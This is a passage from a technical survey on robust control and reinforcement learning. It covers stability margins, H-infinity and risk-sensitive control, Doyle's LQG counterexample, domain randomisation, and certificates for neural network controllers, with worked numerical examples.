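For a linear plant without noise, the optimal loop is stable whenever the discount factor β is close enough to 1, provided the input can stabilise the plant and any growing state shows up in the cost. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a weaker result for nonlinear plants under similar conditions. For any bounded set of starting states and any small target region, the optimal controller brings the state into the region and keeps it there if β is close enough to 1. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the state converges to the equilibrium itself.

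When noise disturbs the state at every step, discounting can't be avoided by setting β = 1, because no policy can bring the cost per step to zero and the undiscounted total is infinite for all of them. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims for a weaker property, recurrence, in which the state keeps returning to a given set. It borrows the example of a robot walking on randomly rough ground, which will certainly fall one day but keeps returning to certain postures until then. The paper proves that, for β close enough to 1, failure comes late on average and the state returns with high probability until then. With additional continuity assumptions, the result still holds under small model errors, but it does not provide a margin that an engineer could compare with a measured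 error.

Some learning methods raise β in stages to find a first stabilising controller. This works because a gain with a finite cost at one discount factor also has a finite cost at every smaller one. *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (2025) proves the corresponding result for stochastic linear plants in continuous time. In the one-state example, u = 0 has a finite cost at β = 0.9, so the search can start there. The optimal gain for β = 0.9 still has a finite cost at β = 0.95, and optimising again at that value gives a closed-loop factor of 0.987, which is stable. According to *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025), the data this approach needs grow with the square of the number of states. The paper proposes learning to control only the unstable part of the plant.

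Another weakness of learning the value function by solving the Bellman equation is that the equation can have many solutions. A discounted Bellman equation has only one when there are finitely many states and actions, but You et al. show that for a linear plant with n states there are generally at least (2n)!/(n!)², or 184,756 for ten states. Without discounting, only one of them gives a stable loop. A network trained to satisfy the equation may converge to one of the others, so they propose a network whose value function is positive by construction. This works without discounting, but with a discount there may be no stabilising solution. In the one-state example at β = 0.9, neither of the two solutions stabilises the loop. The negative one gives a closed-loop factor of 1.087, and the positive one is the unstable optimum.

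### Stable loops with a high cost

A stability margin in turn says little about cost. In the running example with K = 3, suppose the real gain is k times the modelled one. For any k above 1/3, y decays as e^((1−3k)t), so the integral of y² is

y₀²/(2(3k − 1)).

| Relative loss of gain | Integral of y², for y₀ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| approaching 2/3 | unlimited |

The loop is stable in every case, but no finite cost bound holds for all of them.

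Improving the margin can also raise the nominal cost. Suppose the cost is the integral of y² + u². The gain K = 1 + √2 gives the minimum cost, 2.4y₀², and tolerates multiplicative errors of up to 59 per cent. Raising the gain to 10 increases the tolerance to 90 per cent and the cost to 5.6y₀².

Eysenbach and Levine's description of traditional robust control as concerned with stability, independently of any reward function, fits stability margins but not robust performance. Robust performance, which the μ test can establish, bounds a cost for every plant in the set, so it is the closer counterpart of a robust return. However, that cost is a ratio of signal energies for a system starting from rest, whereas a return bound concerns the expected reward from a given starting state.

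### What the perturbation may remember

An H-infinity bound limits the size of Δ but not its complexity. *Robust Policy Optimization in Continuous-time Mixed H2/H∞ Stochastic Control* (2022), for example, considers all stable perturbations with a gain of at most 1/γ. These perturbations can have any number of hidden states, so their present output can depend on signals from long ago.

A robust Markov decision process perturbs transitions between states the engineer has already listed. The perturbation may depend on the whole history, but the next-state distribution must belong to the uncertainty set U(s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A real plant with a hidden state can violate this constraint even when its modelling error is small enough to pass the small-gain test.

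The running example with an actuator lag of 0.5 s, which passed that test earlier, shows how. If y starts at 1 with the actuator at rest, it oscillates as it decays and first crosses zero after about 1.15 s. At that moment u is also zero, so the nominal model predicts that y will stay at zero. But the actuator is still responding to earlier commands, and y is changing at −1.38 per second.

If the set U(s, a) allows only a relative error in u, it cannot contain this motion, because any multiple of zero is zero. The engineer could instead allow a shift of fixed size. With one decision every 0.1 s, the lag moves y by about 0.13 before the next decision, so a Wasserstein set of radius 0.13 covers this transition. But this set also allows a shift of 0.13 in the same direction at every step, which would hold y at about 0.6 indefinitely. The real loop settles at zero, so the enlarged set makes the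 return bound much too pessimistic.

Adding the actuator's output to the state removes this problem, because the lag becomes an uncertain parameter in a model with two known states. If no sensor measures the actuator, the policy can use recent actions instead. The effect of each action on the actuator is multiplied by e^(−0.2) at each step, so the last 20 actions determine its output to within about 2 per cent. More generally, the engineer can model the task as partially observed and have the policy act on its history of measurements.

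These extensions narrow the gap, but the engineer has to decide in advance which hidden states to include, and each one makes the computation harder. With 100 levels per variable, a table grows from 100 entries for one variable to 100 million for four. A single bound on the size of Δ covers any number of lags, delays and bending modes, as long as their combined error stays below the bound.

### H-infinity control as a game

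H-infinity control and robust reinforcement learning meet in game theory. The H-infinity synthesis section derived an identity for a plant that starts at rest. If it starts at x₀ and returns to rest, the identity becomes

‖e‖² − γ²‖d‖² = x₀ᵀXx₀ + ‖u − u*‖² − γ²‖d − d*‖²,

where u* = −B₂ᵀXx and d* = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx. Suppose one player chooses u to minimise the left side and an opponent chooses d to maximise it. The opponent gains from a large error e but pays γ² for each unit of squared disturbance energy. If the controller plays u*, the total cannot exceed x₀ᵀXx₀ whatever the opponent does. If the opponent plays d*, the total cannot fall below it. These are therefore the best strategies for both sides.

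The plant of the running example makes this concrete. Let dx/dt = x + d + u and e = (x, u), and suppose the controller measures x directly. For γ = 2, the Riccati equation gives X ≈ 3.10, so

u* = −3.10x and d* = 0.77x.

The worst disturbance is proportional to the state, so it acts exactly like a model error that moves the plant's pole from 1 to 1.77.

In a robust Markov decision process, the opponent chooses transition probabilities instead of a disturbance. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) studies an intermediate case, in which the opponent chooses the probability distribution of the disturbance on a linear plant.

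Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning. They point out that a modelling error acts like a state-dependent disturbance, so treating it as independent random noise may mislead. Their method trains an actor that chooses u, a "disturber" that chooses d, and a critic that estimates the game's value.

A version of the method learned to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. It then also succeeded with a mass of 3 kg and a coefficient of 0.3. A controller trained by standard reinforcement learning failed on the changed pendulum, although it needed fewer swings on the original one. The test shows robustness to one large change but does not establish a bound for a whole set of changes.

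Morimoto and Doya also report that, for the linearised pendulum, learning converged to the analytical H-infinity solution. However, their objective discounts later rewards by e^(−t/τ), which adds a term to their Riccati equation. The equation's solution is therefore the H-infinity solution for a more stable plant, and its γ is not guaranteed to hold for the real one. The table shows how large the effect can be for the plant of the running example, listing the gain for a requested γ of 2 and the norm that the real loop achieves.

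| Time constant τ | Gain | Norm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| no discount | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| 2 s | 2.53 | 1.78 |
| 1 s | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 s | 1.15 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 s | 0.87 | unstable |

At τ = 0.5 s, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for perturbations below about 0.1, instead of the intended 0.5.

### Risk-sensitive cost

The same game arises from a purely random model if the engineer penalises bad runs more heavily. Let C be the total cost of a run. A risk-sensitive controller minimises

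2γ² log E[e^(C/(2γ²))]

instead of the average E[C]. If C is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the average is 5, but the risk-sensitive cost is 6.2 for γ² = 5 and 8.6 for γ² = 1. As γ grows, it approaches the average.

The link to the game comes from a formula closely related to the one for KL sets:

2γ² log E_p[e^(C/(2γ²))] = max over q of ( E_q[C] − 2γ² KL(q‖p) ).

Here an opponent replaces the nominal distribution p with a worse distribution q and incurs a penalty for the divergence between them. By the Gaussian formula in the previous section, the penalty for shifting the mean of unit-variance noise by d is γ²|d|², the same as in the H-infinity game. The opponent may also change the spread of the noise, which in linear-quadratic problems changes the value of the game but not the best controller.

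*Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) credits the linear-quadratic result to David Jacobson in 1973. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) cites extensive later work on the equivalence between H-infinity disturbance attenuation, risk-sensitive control and linear-quadratic games. *Linear and dynamic programs for risk-sensitive cost minimization* (2021) shows a similar result for problems with finitely many states, where the risk-sensitive cost is also the value of a zero-sum game.

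Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use this equivalence to obtain a stability guarantee. Their plant is linear, with a disturbance w_t and a measured state x_t, and e_t collects the weighted state and control. Their Riccati equation gives a matrix P such that, for every possible disturbance,

x_tᵀPx_t ≥ |e_t|² − γ²|w_t|² + x_(t+1)ᵀPx_(t+1).

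Adding this up over time, starting from rest, gives ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖w‖. The optimal risk-sensitive controller makes the norm from w to e strictly smaller than γ. By the small-gain theorem, the loop therefore stays stable when any model error Δ of size up to 1/γ feeds e back into w, and the matrix P certifies this for all such errors.

The table applies three designs to the one-state plant from the discounting example, with a disturbance added to the state.

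| Design | Gain | Closed-loop factor | Size of Δ tolerated | Discounted cost at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted optimum, β = 0.9 | 0.027 | 1.023 | none | 0.030 |
| Undiscounted optimum | 0.106 | 0.944 | below 0.51 | 0.062 |
| Risk-sensitive, γ = 2 | 0.139 | 0.911 | below 0.62 | 0.080 |

The risk-sensitive design is the most robust and has the highest discounted cost. The undiscounted optimum also has a reasonable margin here, but only because the controller measures the whole state. The next section shows how small the margin can become when the controller must estimate the state from noisy measurements.

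Cui and colleagues also learn the risk-sensitive controller from data. The outer loop of their algorithm improves the controller, and the inner loop finds the worst disturbance for it. They prove that small errors in each step leave the result near the optimum. Since the optimal norm is strictly below γ, a gain close enough to the optimum has the same guarantee. How close depends on the plant, so an engineer who doesn't know the plant can't calculate it directly. The proof also relies on linearity, so it doesn't apply to a neural network controlling a nonlinear machine.

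### Tasks that suit return bounds

Many tasks have no useful notion of a stability margin. Grand-Clément and colleagues mention medical decisions, where the states are a patient's health conditions, the actions are treatments, and the transition probabilities are estimated with error. These problems have no signal whose energy could grow, and doubling the treatment does not double the response. Users can still compare treatments by their robust return, under whatever reward they choose. In finance, the discount can also be part of the problem, because money received later may be worth less.

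Return bounds also allow for random events and nonlinear motion. The machine in the previous section has no linear model and eventually fails under any policy, but the robust return still distinguishes gentle running from full speed. A long-run average would not, because it is zero for any machine that eventually fails.

The running example with the actuator limit is another case, because no controller can stabilise it from every starting point. A return bound applies to each starting state separately, so it can still show, for instance, how long a policy can delay the loss of control.

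## Why training for reward can leave almost no margin

Most real controllers have to estimate part of the state from noisy sensors, and even an optimal controller can then have almost no stability margin.

### The guarantee with full measurement

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the state feedback u = −Kx that minimises the integral of |C₁x|² + u², where C₁ weights the state. For a plant with one input, rearranging the Riccati equation gives

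|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + |C₁(iωI − A)⁻¹B|²,

where L = K(sI − A)⁻¹B. The right-hand side is at least 1, so L(iω) stays at least a distance of 1 from the point −1, and |S| never exceeds 1. In the terms used earlier, this is a disk margin of at least 1 with skew 1. It guarantees stability for gain factors from one half to infinity, or for phase shifts of up to 60 degrees.

In the running example with cost qy² + u², the optimal gain is K = 1 + √(1 + q), and the loop is stable for gain factors above 1/K. As q falls towards zero, K approaches 2 and this limit approaches one half, so no general guarantee could cover gain factors below one half.

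The result also requires that the cost contain no product of state and control (Bernhardsson and Åström, *Control System Design*), and it holds only in continuous time. A sampled controller approaches these margins as its sampling rate rises (Postlethwaite, 2000, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*). For example, the undiscounted optimum for the one-state plant of the previous section tolerates gain factors from 0.47 to about 19, whereas the continuous-time result sets no upper limit.

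### Doyle's counterexample

LQG control combines the LQR gain with a Kalman filter, the estimator that minimises the average squared error. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination, unlike LQR alone, has no guaranteed margins.

His plant has two states and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The process noise w has intensity n and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal feedback multiplies both state estimates by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter corrects both estimates with the gain d = 2 + √(4 + n).

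Now suppose the actuator delivers m times what the controller commands. The constant term of the closed-loop polynomial is 1 + (1 − m)df, which must be positive for stability, so

m < 1 + 1/(df).

Since f and d are always above 4, this loop cannot tolerate a gain increase of more than 1/16, or 6.25 per cent, for any q and n. With q = n = 1000, the limit is 0.088 per cent. If the controller could measure both states exactly, the same feedback gain would stabilise the plant for every m above 0.059.

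### The same problem as reinforcement learning

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) turned Doyle's example into a partially observed reinforcement learning task. The policy receives only y, and its reward at each step is the negative of the LQG cost. They sampled the plant every 0.1 s, set q and the noise intensity to 1000, and averaged the reward over an unlimited run instead of discounting it.

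The policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, a class that includes the optimal LQG controller. The search started from 30,000 random points and took 100 gradient steps from each.

| Controller | Average cost | Stable gain factors | Phase margin | Symmetric disk margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 1.373 × 10⁵ | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° | 1.0007 |
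| Best policy found | 1.488 × 10⁵ | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° | 1.009 |

The last column uses the paper's own scale, on which 1 means no margin and 1.009 means that the symmetric disk reaches from 1/1.009 to 1.009. The learned policy's cost function value is 8.3 per cent above the optimum. The policy is somewhat less fragile than the optimal controller, but a 1.1 per cent rise in motor gain would still destabilise it, and few actuators are that consistent from one robot to the next.

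Sampling accounts for part of the lost margin. If both states were measured, the published feedback gains would tolerate gain factors from about 0.19 to 1.35, well short of the continuous-time guarantee. Adding the estimator reduces the upper limit to 1.0007.

Venkataraman and Seiler computed the reward and its gradient exactly by solving Lyapunov equations, which are linear equations for the long-run covariance of the signals. A reinforcement learning algorithm would normally estimate the reward from simulated runs. The small margins therefore can't be due to too little data. But the experiment doesn't show where a noisier algorithm would stop, which might be further from the optimum, with more margin or none.

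A larger network would not by itself improve the stability margins. The LQG controller is optimal among all controllers that use past measurements, including nonlinear ones, so better training on this reward brings the cost of any sufficiently flexible policy closer to the LQG cost. Nothing in the reward prevents the policy's margins from being as small as the LQG controller's.

*React to Surprises* (2025) trained neural policies that added a recurrent network to a stabilising linear controller on a version of Doyle's example. Some policies appeared stable for the 100 s of a training run but diverged in longer tests. Such slow divergence is typical of this plant. With Doyle's optimal controller in continuous time, an actuator gain 0.1 per cent too high makes the loop unstable, but the growing part of the response increases by only about 22 per cent in 100 s.

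### Why the reward ignores the margin

The expected reward depends only on how the policy performs on one model, so the objective leaves out its performance on neighbouring models, which determines the margin. For the optimal sampled controller, the long-run cost is finite at the nominal gain and infinite when the gain is 0.1 per cent higher, but training uses only the cost at the nominal gain.

In some problems, training for reward on one model still protects the margin. In the running example, the nominal cost grows without limit as K falls towards 1, so the optimum stays well away from instability. The identity above guarantees this for every LQR when the full state is measured, but no such identity holds once the loop contains an estimator.

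In Doyle's example, noisier training makes the policy less robust. Noise, like any outside disturbance, can't change the closed-loop poles, but a gain error can because it adds (m − 1)u, which is proportional to the controller's own output and returns through the sensor. A controller can therefore handle large random disturbances well and still fail when the gain is slightly wrong.

The effect also depends on where the noise enters. The table gives the largest gain increase that the optimal controller tolerates in continuous time with q = 1000. The middle column uses Doyle's noise, which pushes both states equally. In the last column, the noise enters only with the control signal.

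| Noise intensity n | Noise in both states | Noise at the control input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| 1000 | 0.088% | 9.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0093% | 35% |

Noise at the control input makes the filter rely less on the commanded u, which a gain error corrupts. Loop transfer recovery, one of the older model-based remedies that Venkataraman and Seiler list, uses this effect by adding fictitious noise to the filter design. Simply increasing every noise source in a simulator does not guarantee the same effect.

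Venkataraman and Seiler note that changing the reward to penalize the state less improves robustness in Doyle's example, although engineers would often raise that penalty to get tighter control. But by the formula above, even a penalty close to zero leaves a tolerance of at most 6.25 per cent in the continuous-time version.

### Random input gains

Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to introduce model error during training. They multiply the control signal by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, and average the reward over δ as well as over the noise. If there are several inputs, each gets its own independent δ. The method needs no model, so it also works for training on hardware.

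The search ran 20 times on Doyle's example at each of b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both the disk margin and the cost on the nominal plant rose with b, so the engineer can use b to trade performance for robustness.

The second example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a rigid-body mode at 1 rad/s and a lightly damped bending mode at 10 rad/s. The optimal LQG controller has four internal states, a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. The learned policies had only three internal states, so they could not reproduce it. Without random gains, 25 searches gave costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085 and disk margins between 1.0131 and 1.31. Policies with similar rewards therefore tolerated gain increases ranging from 1 per cent to 31 per cent, and even the best margin was below the customary factor of 2. Random gains again raised both the margin and the cost.

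These results are numerical, and Venkataraman and Seiler left the theory behind them for future work.

### Domain randomisation

Random input gain is a special case of domain randomisation, which robotics researchers widely use to prepare policies for real hardware. Engineers vary a simulator's parameters during training and optimise the average reward. In an idealised setting, there is a good case that this already solves the problem. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) observes that the average long-run cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise a set of plants with non-zero probability. A finite average would therefore mean that the controller stabilises almost every plant in the randomised set.

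In practice, training averages cost over finite runs on a finite sample of plants. An unstable plant then has a finite cost, which lower costs on other plants can offset. If 1 per cent of the plants have ten times the cost of the rest, the average rises by only 9 per cent. Training will still favour a controller with this flaw if lower costs on the other 99 per cent more than offset the rise. Training may also miss these high-cost plants, since a random batch of 64 has a 53 per cent chance of containing none of them.

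*React to Surprises* gives an example of such a failure. Policies were trained to balance a pole on a cart, using batches of 64 random pole masses between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. One type of recurrent policy performed well over most of that range but became unstable for light poles, although it had trained on them. Within the training horizon, its response looked much like that of a stable policy. *React to Surprises* says that longer runs, more samples and further tuning might produce stabilising policies.

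For linear plants with full state measurement, one can at least prove stability for the sampled plants. Pasdar and Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, start from a gain that stabilises every sampled plant and limit each update so that the new gain still does. Their proof relies on the sample being finite, and it doesn't cover the plants in between. Suppose that one gain gives two sampled plants the closed-loop matrices with rows

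(0, 3), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (3, 0).

Each loop brings any state to zero in two steps. With the same gain, the plant halfway between the two has the closed-loop matrix with rows (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), so the state grows by 50 per cent per step.

Even a perfect result would cover only the parameters the engineer randomised. The seventh-order loop from the section on margins would pass a random-gain test with b = 0.4, but a small rise in gain and a little extra lag together destabilise it.

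Unmodelled lag can be especially harmful to a learned controller. In *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) used a simple motor model with an additional time constant τ that the controller could not observe. They compared a model-free method, which learned its feedback directly from data, with a model-based one, which first fitted a two-state model. They made each controller as fast as possible while keeping |S| below 1.7 and |T| below 1.3. Times are relative to the motor's main time constant.

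| Hidden time constant τ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

A hidden lag of one hundredth of the main time constant made the model-free controller more than ten times slower at the same margins. Svedlund and colleagues report that low-pass filtering the signals helps considerably, but that the model-free method remains less robust.

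Domain randomisation has clearer advantages for average performance. Fujinami and colleagues study the same problem as Dean and colleagues, in which the model is estimated from N experiments, and randomise over a confidence region around the estimate. For large N, the extra cost shrinks as 1/N, which is the best possible rate. They also improve the known bound for robust control from 1/√N to 1/N, although with a larger constant. However, robust control can stabilise the plant with cruder estimates, and so with less data. Domain randomisation needs only gradients, so it extends more easily to nonlinear simulators.

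### Measuring a margin on the plant

An engineer without a model can measure margins by experiment. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, multiply the control signal by a test factor, or delay the measurement, and check whether the machine stays near its equilibrium. They use a binary search to find the largest change at which it still does. Their algorithm optimizes the reward and this margin as separate objectives.

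Each method produced five controllers, trained in simulation to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. Each controller then had five attempts per test on the real device. The table shows how often the pendulum fell.

| Hardware test | Reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and lower gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise in the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
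| Noise in the sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 g added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Two controllers were also trained directly on the hardware, one for reward only and one for both reward and lower gain margin. With 9 g added, the reward-only controller always failed and the one also trained for gain margin never did. With 5 g and noise added, neither failed, and the reward-only controller had the higher return.

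The measured margin is an estimate with no bound on its error, as Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge. Their runs lasted five seconds because, they argued, unstable controllers usually diverge quickly, but some controllers that had seemed stable proved unstable in longer simulations. In Doyle's continuous-time example, the gain must be about 8 per cent too high for the growing part of the response to increase by a factor of e in five seconds. A five-second test could therefore overstate the true limit of 0.088 per cent by a factor of about ninety.

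The return cannot replace such tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) states that cumulative cost is not enough to tell whether a system is stable, and derives a probability of stability that rises with the number and length of the recorded runs.

Measuring S directly can reveal a small margin without destabilising the machine. In Doyle's loop with q = n = 1000, S at zero frequency is 1 + df, so a small constant reference eventually produces an error about 1,136 times as large. The slowest part of the response has a time constant of about 32 s, so the engineer would have to wait several minutes to see the full error. The result would apply only to that machine in its present condition.

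## Proving a margin for a trained neural network

Showing that a margin holds across a whole uncertainty set requires a proof. The earlier tests don't apply directly because a neural network is nonlinear and so has no transfer function. The standard method replaces the network's nonlinear parts with bounds, as robust control does with Δ. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) developed this method for feedforward networks and uncertain plants in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, and later papers build on it.

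### From a network to a matrix inequality

A network alternates linear steps, which multiply by weights and add biases, with activation functions, each of which acts on a single number. Let v_i be the number entering activation i and w_i the number leaving it. The proof first separates all the activations from the weights and the plant model. With the biases set to zero for now, the weights and the plant model form a linear system. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) point out in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* that the uncertain systems of robust control have the same form, with Δ in place of the activations.

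The second step bounds each activation. The function tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is never larger in size, while ReLU(v) is v when v is positive and zero otherwise. Both therefore satisfy

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Engineers call this a sector bound because it confines the graph of the activation to the sector between the lines of slope 0 and slope 1.

The third step bounds the plant error with an integral quadratic constraint. This is a quadratic expression in the input p and output q of a perturbation whose integral over time is never negative. If Δ has an energy gain of at most r, for example, then

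∫₀ᵀ (r²|p|² − |q|²) dt ≥ 0 for every T.

Similar constraints describe delays and saturation. Passing p and q through a filter first makes the bound depend on frequency.

In the last step, a computer searches for a positive definite matrix X and non-negative multipliers λ_i and κ such that

2xᵀX(dx/dt) + Σ λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i) + κ(r²|p|² − |q|²) < 0

for all x, w and q that are not all zero. Here x is the state of the loop, and dx/dt, v and p stand for the linear expressions in x, w and q that the first step produced. The first term is the rate of change of xᵀXx. The other two terms can't have a negative integral in the real loop, so xᵀXx can never exceed its starting value, and the strict inequality forces x to zero.

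The left side is quadratic in x, w and q but linear in the unknowns X, λ and κ. The condition therefore requires a symmetric matrix with entries linear in the unknowns to be negative definite. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can solve such problems. The multipliers serve the same purpose as the constant D-scalings in the μ test. As in that test, a failed search does not prove that the loop is unstable.

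Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, use this method to certify a disk margin. They stack the outputs of Δ and of the activations in one vector w and the inputs in v, so that dx/dt = Ax + Bw and v = Cx + Dw. With semicolons separating block rows, their condition is

[AᵀX + XA, XB; BᵀX, 0] + [C, D; 0, I]ᵀ M [C, D; 0, I] ≤ 0,

where M contains the multipliers and the disk size α. Bisection on α gives the largest disk margin the method can certify. Their Δ may be nonlinear or vary with time, so the margin covers more than the linear changes considered earlier.

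Calafiore and El Ghaoui use a similar inequality to bound the return. They add the cost of each step to a discounted version of the condition, which makes xᵀXx an upper bound on the discounted cost from x. They use a separate inequality for stability because a bound on discounted cost does not guarantee it.

### A network with one neuron

The plant of the running example, P = 1/(s − 1), is small enough to do all this by hand. Let the controller be

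u = −φ(y), with φ(y) = 1.5y + 4.5 tanh(y).

The function φ is one tanh neuron plus a direct linear connection. The ratio φ(y)/y is 6 near y = 0 and falls towards 1.5 as y grows.

The small-gain theorem can't use the loop as it stands, since P is unstable. But one can shift the linear part of the controller into the plant. Write φ(y) = 3.75y + ψ(y), where 3.75 is the middle of the range and |ψ(y)| is at most 2.25|y|. Then

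dy/dt = −2.75y − ψ(y).

The linear part is now 1/(s + 2.75), with a gain of 1/2.75. The product of the gains is 2.25/2.75 ≈ 0.82, which is below 1, so the loop is stable. The same argument applies to any controller whose ratio φ(y)/y stays between 1.5 and 6.

Now add a multiplicative plant error, so that dy/dt = y + u + q, where q = Δu and Δ has a gain of at most 0.3. Taking X = 1 and κ = 2, the condition becomes

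2y(y − φ + q) + 0.3(φ − 1.5y)(6y − φ) + 2(0.09φ² − q²) < 0.

The middle term is the sector bound, since (φ − 1.5y)(6y − φ) equals 20.25w(y − w) with w = tanh(y). The left side is negative unless y, φ and q are all zero. The certificate is therefore the three numbers 1, 0.3 and 2.

Other multipliers extend the certificate to any error below 1/3. This limit is exact. If the plant loses 40 per cent of its gain, then dy/dt = 0.1y − 2.7 tanh(y), and y grows without bound once it exceeds 27. An engineer who linearised the network at y = 0 would find a gain of 6 and conclude that the loop tolerates a loss of 83 per cent, which is true only for small displacements.

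### Saturation and regions of attraction

Without its direct connection, a tanh network has a bounded output. Like the saturated actuator described earlier, it can't bring y back once y is too large, so no global certificate exists. The proof can only cover a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a globally stabilising network unlikely in general and also give only local guarantees.

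With an exact model, the controller u = −6 tanh(y) returns the loop to zero from any y between about −6 and 6. While |y| is below about 4, the ratio 6 tanh(y)/y stays between 1.5 and 6, so the three-number certificate applies again. The certificate also shows that y² can't exceed its starting value, so a loop that starts in this range stays in it. Tolerating plant errors of up to 30 per cent therefore reduces the guaranteed region from |y| below about 6 to |y| below about 4.

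For larger networks, the engineer assumes an interval for the inputs to the first layer and computes the intervals this implies for every later layer. A narrower interval gives a tighter sector. For inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, tanh lies between lines through the origin with slopes 0.895 and 1. The program must then find an ellipsoid of states, xᵀXx ≤ 1, that keeps the first-layer inputs within the assumed interval. If the interval is too narrow, the ellipsoid must be small, and if it is too wide, the sectors are too loose to prove anything. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of interval widths.

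They give two examples, each using a controller with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The first controls an inverted pendulum with a motor limited to 0.7 N m, slightly less than the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. The certificate covers an ellipsoid of states with angles below 0.73 rad (42 degrees). It assumes the inputs to the first layer stay within 0.1 of zero, where tanh differs from a straight line by at most 0.3 per cent, so the first layer is almost linear throughout the certified region. The perturbation in this example represents the pendulum's known sine nonlinearity, and the proof does not cover any unmodelled dynamics.

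The second example does cover them. The network steers a car at 28 m/s, and the steering actuator may have any stable linear error with an H-infinity norm of up to 0.1. If the error only changes the gain, this allows less than 1 dB in either direction, far short of the customary 6 dB. Yin and colleagues also assume that the unmodelled dynamics start at rest, so the certified region may not hold if a bending mode is already vibrating.

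A saturating network can still be worth using despite these limitations. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that, for one unstable scalar plant with hard actuator limits, a neural controller achieves a lower discounted cost than any linear controller that satisfies those limits.

### What sector bounds lose

The sector between slopes 0 and 1 contains the zero function, so any certificate that relies on this sector alone also proves the loop stable when every activation outputs zero. Such a certificate can exist for an unstable plant only if the controller has a direct linear connection that stabilises the plant by itself, as the 1.5y term does in the one-neuron network. Otherwise the engineer needs a local sector whose lower slope is above zero.

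Local sectors do not help with ReLU networks whose activations switch at the equilibrium, because ReLU has slope 0 on one side of the switch and slope 1 on the other, however small the region. The network

u = 3 ReLU(−y) − 3 ReLU(y)

shows how much this can lose. It computes exactly u = −3y, the controller that tolerates relative errors of up to 2/3. But the sector test bounds the two neurons separately, so it has to allow both outputs to be zero at once. It can't certify even the nominal loop.

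*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) applies similar quadratic constraints to plants that contain products of state and input, and acknowledges that the constraints make the result conservative.

Additional constraints can recover some of the loss. For activations such as tanh, the slope also lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much w can change from one time step to the next. Yin and colleagues add a constraint of this kind, called "off-by-one", to the car example. The certified region's volume grows by a factor of about 1.9. (The paper treats a determinant as proportional to volume, but volume is proportional to the determinant's square root.) The widest interval for which the program finds a certificate also grows, from 0.67 to 1.4. The constraint adds one state per neuron, so X must cover 64 states in addition to the car's four.

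### Biases

Biases can move the equilibrium. If the engineer knows the new equilibrium, they can centre the sector bounds on it, as in the first theorem of Yin and colleagues. In their theorem for uncertain plants, the equilibrium is at the origin, and they train the pendulum network without biases to keep it there. Junnarkar and colleagues exclude biases for the same reason.

The difficulty is that the equilibrium may depend on the unknown plant. In the running example with u = −3y + 1, the output settles at 0.5 if the model is exact, but at 1 if the real plant has half the modelled gain.

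Incremental analysis avoids this by comparing two trajectories of the same loop. Let δv and δw be the differences between the two trajectories' activation inputs and outputs. The biases cancel in these differences, and the slope bound gives δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0. A certificate then proves that any two trajectories converge to each other.

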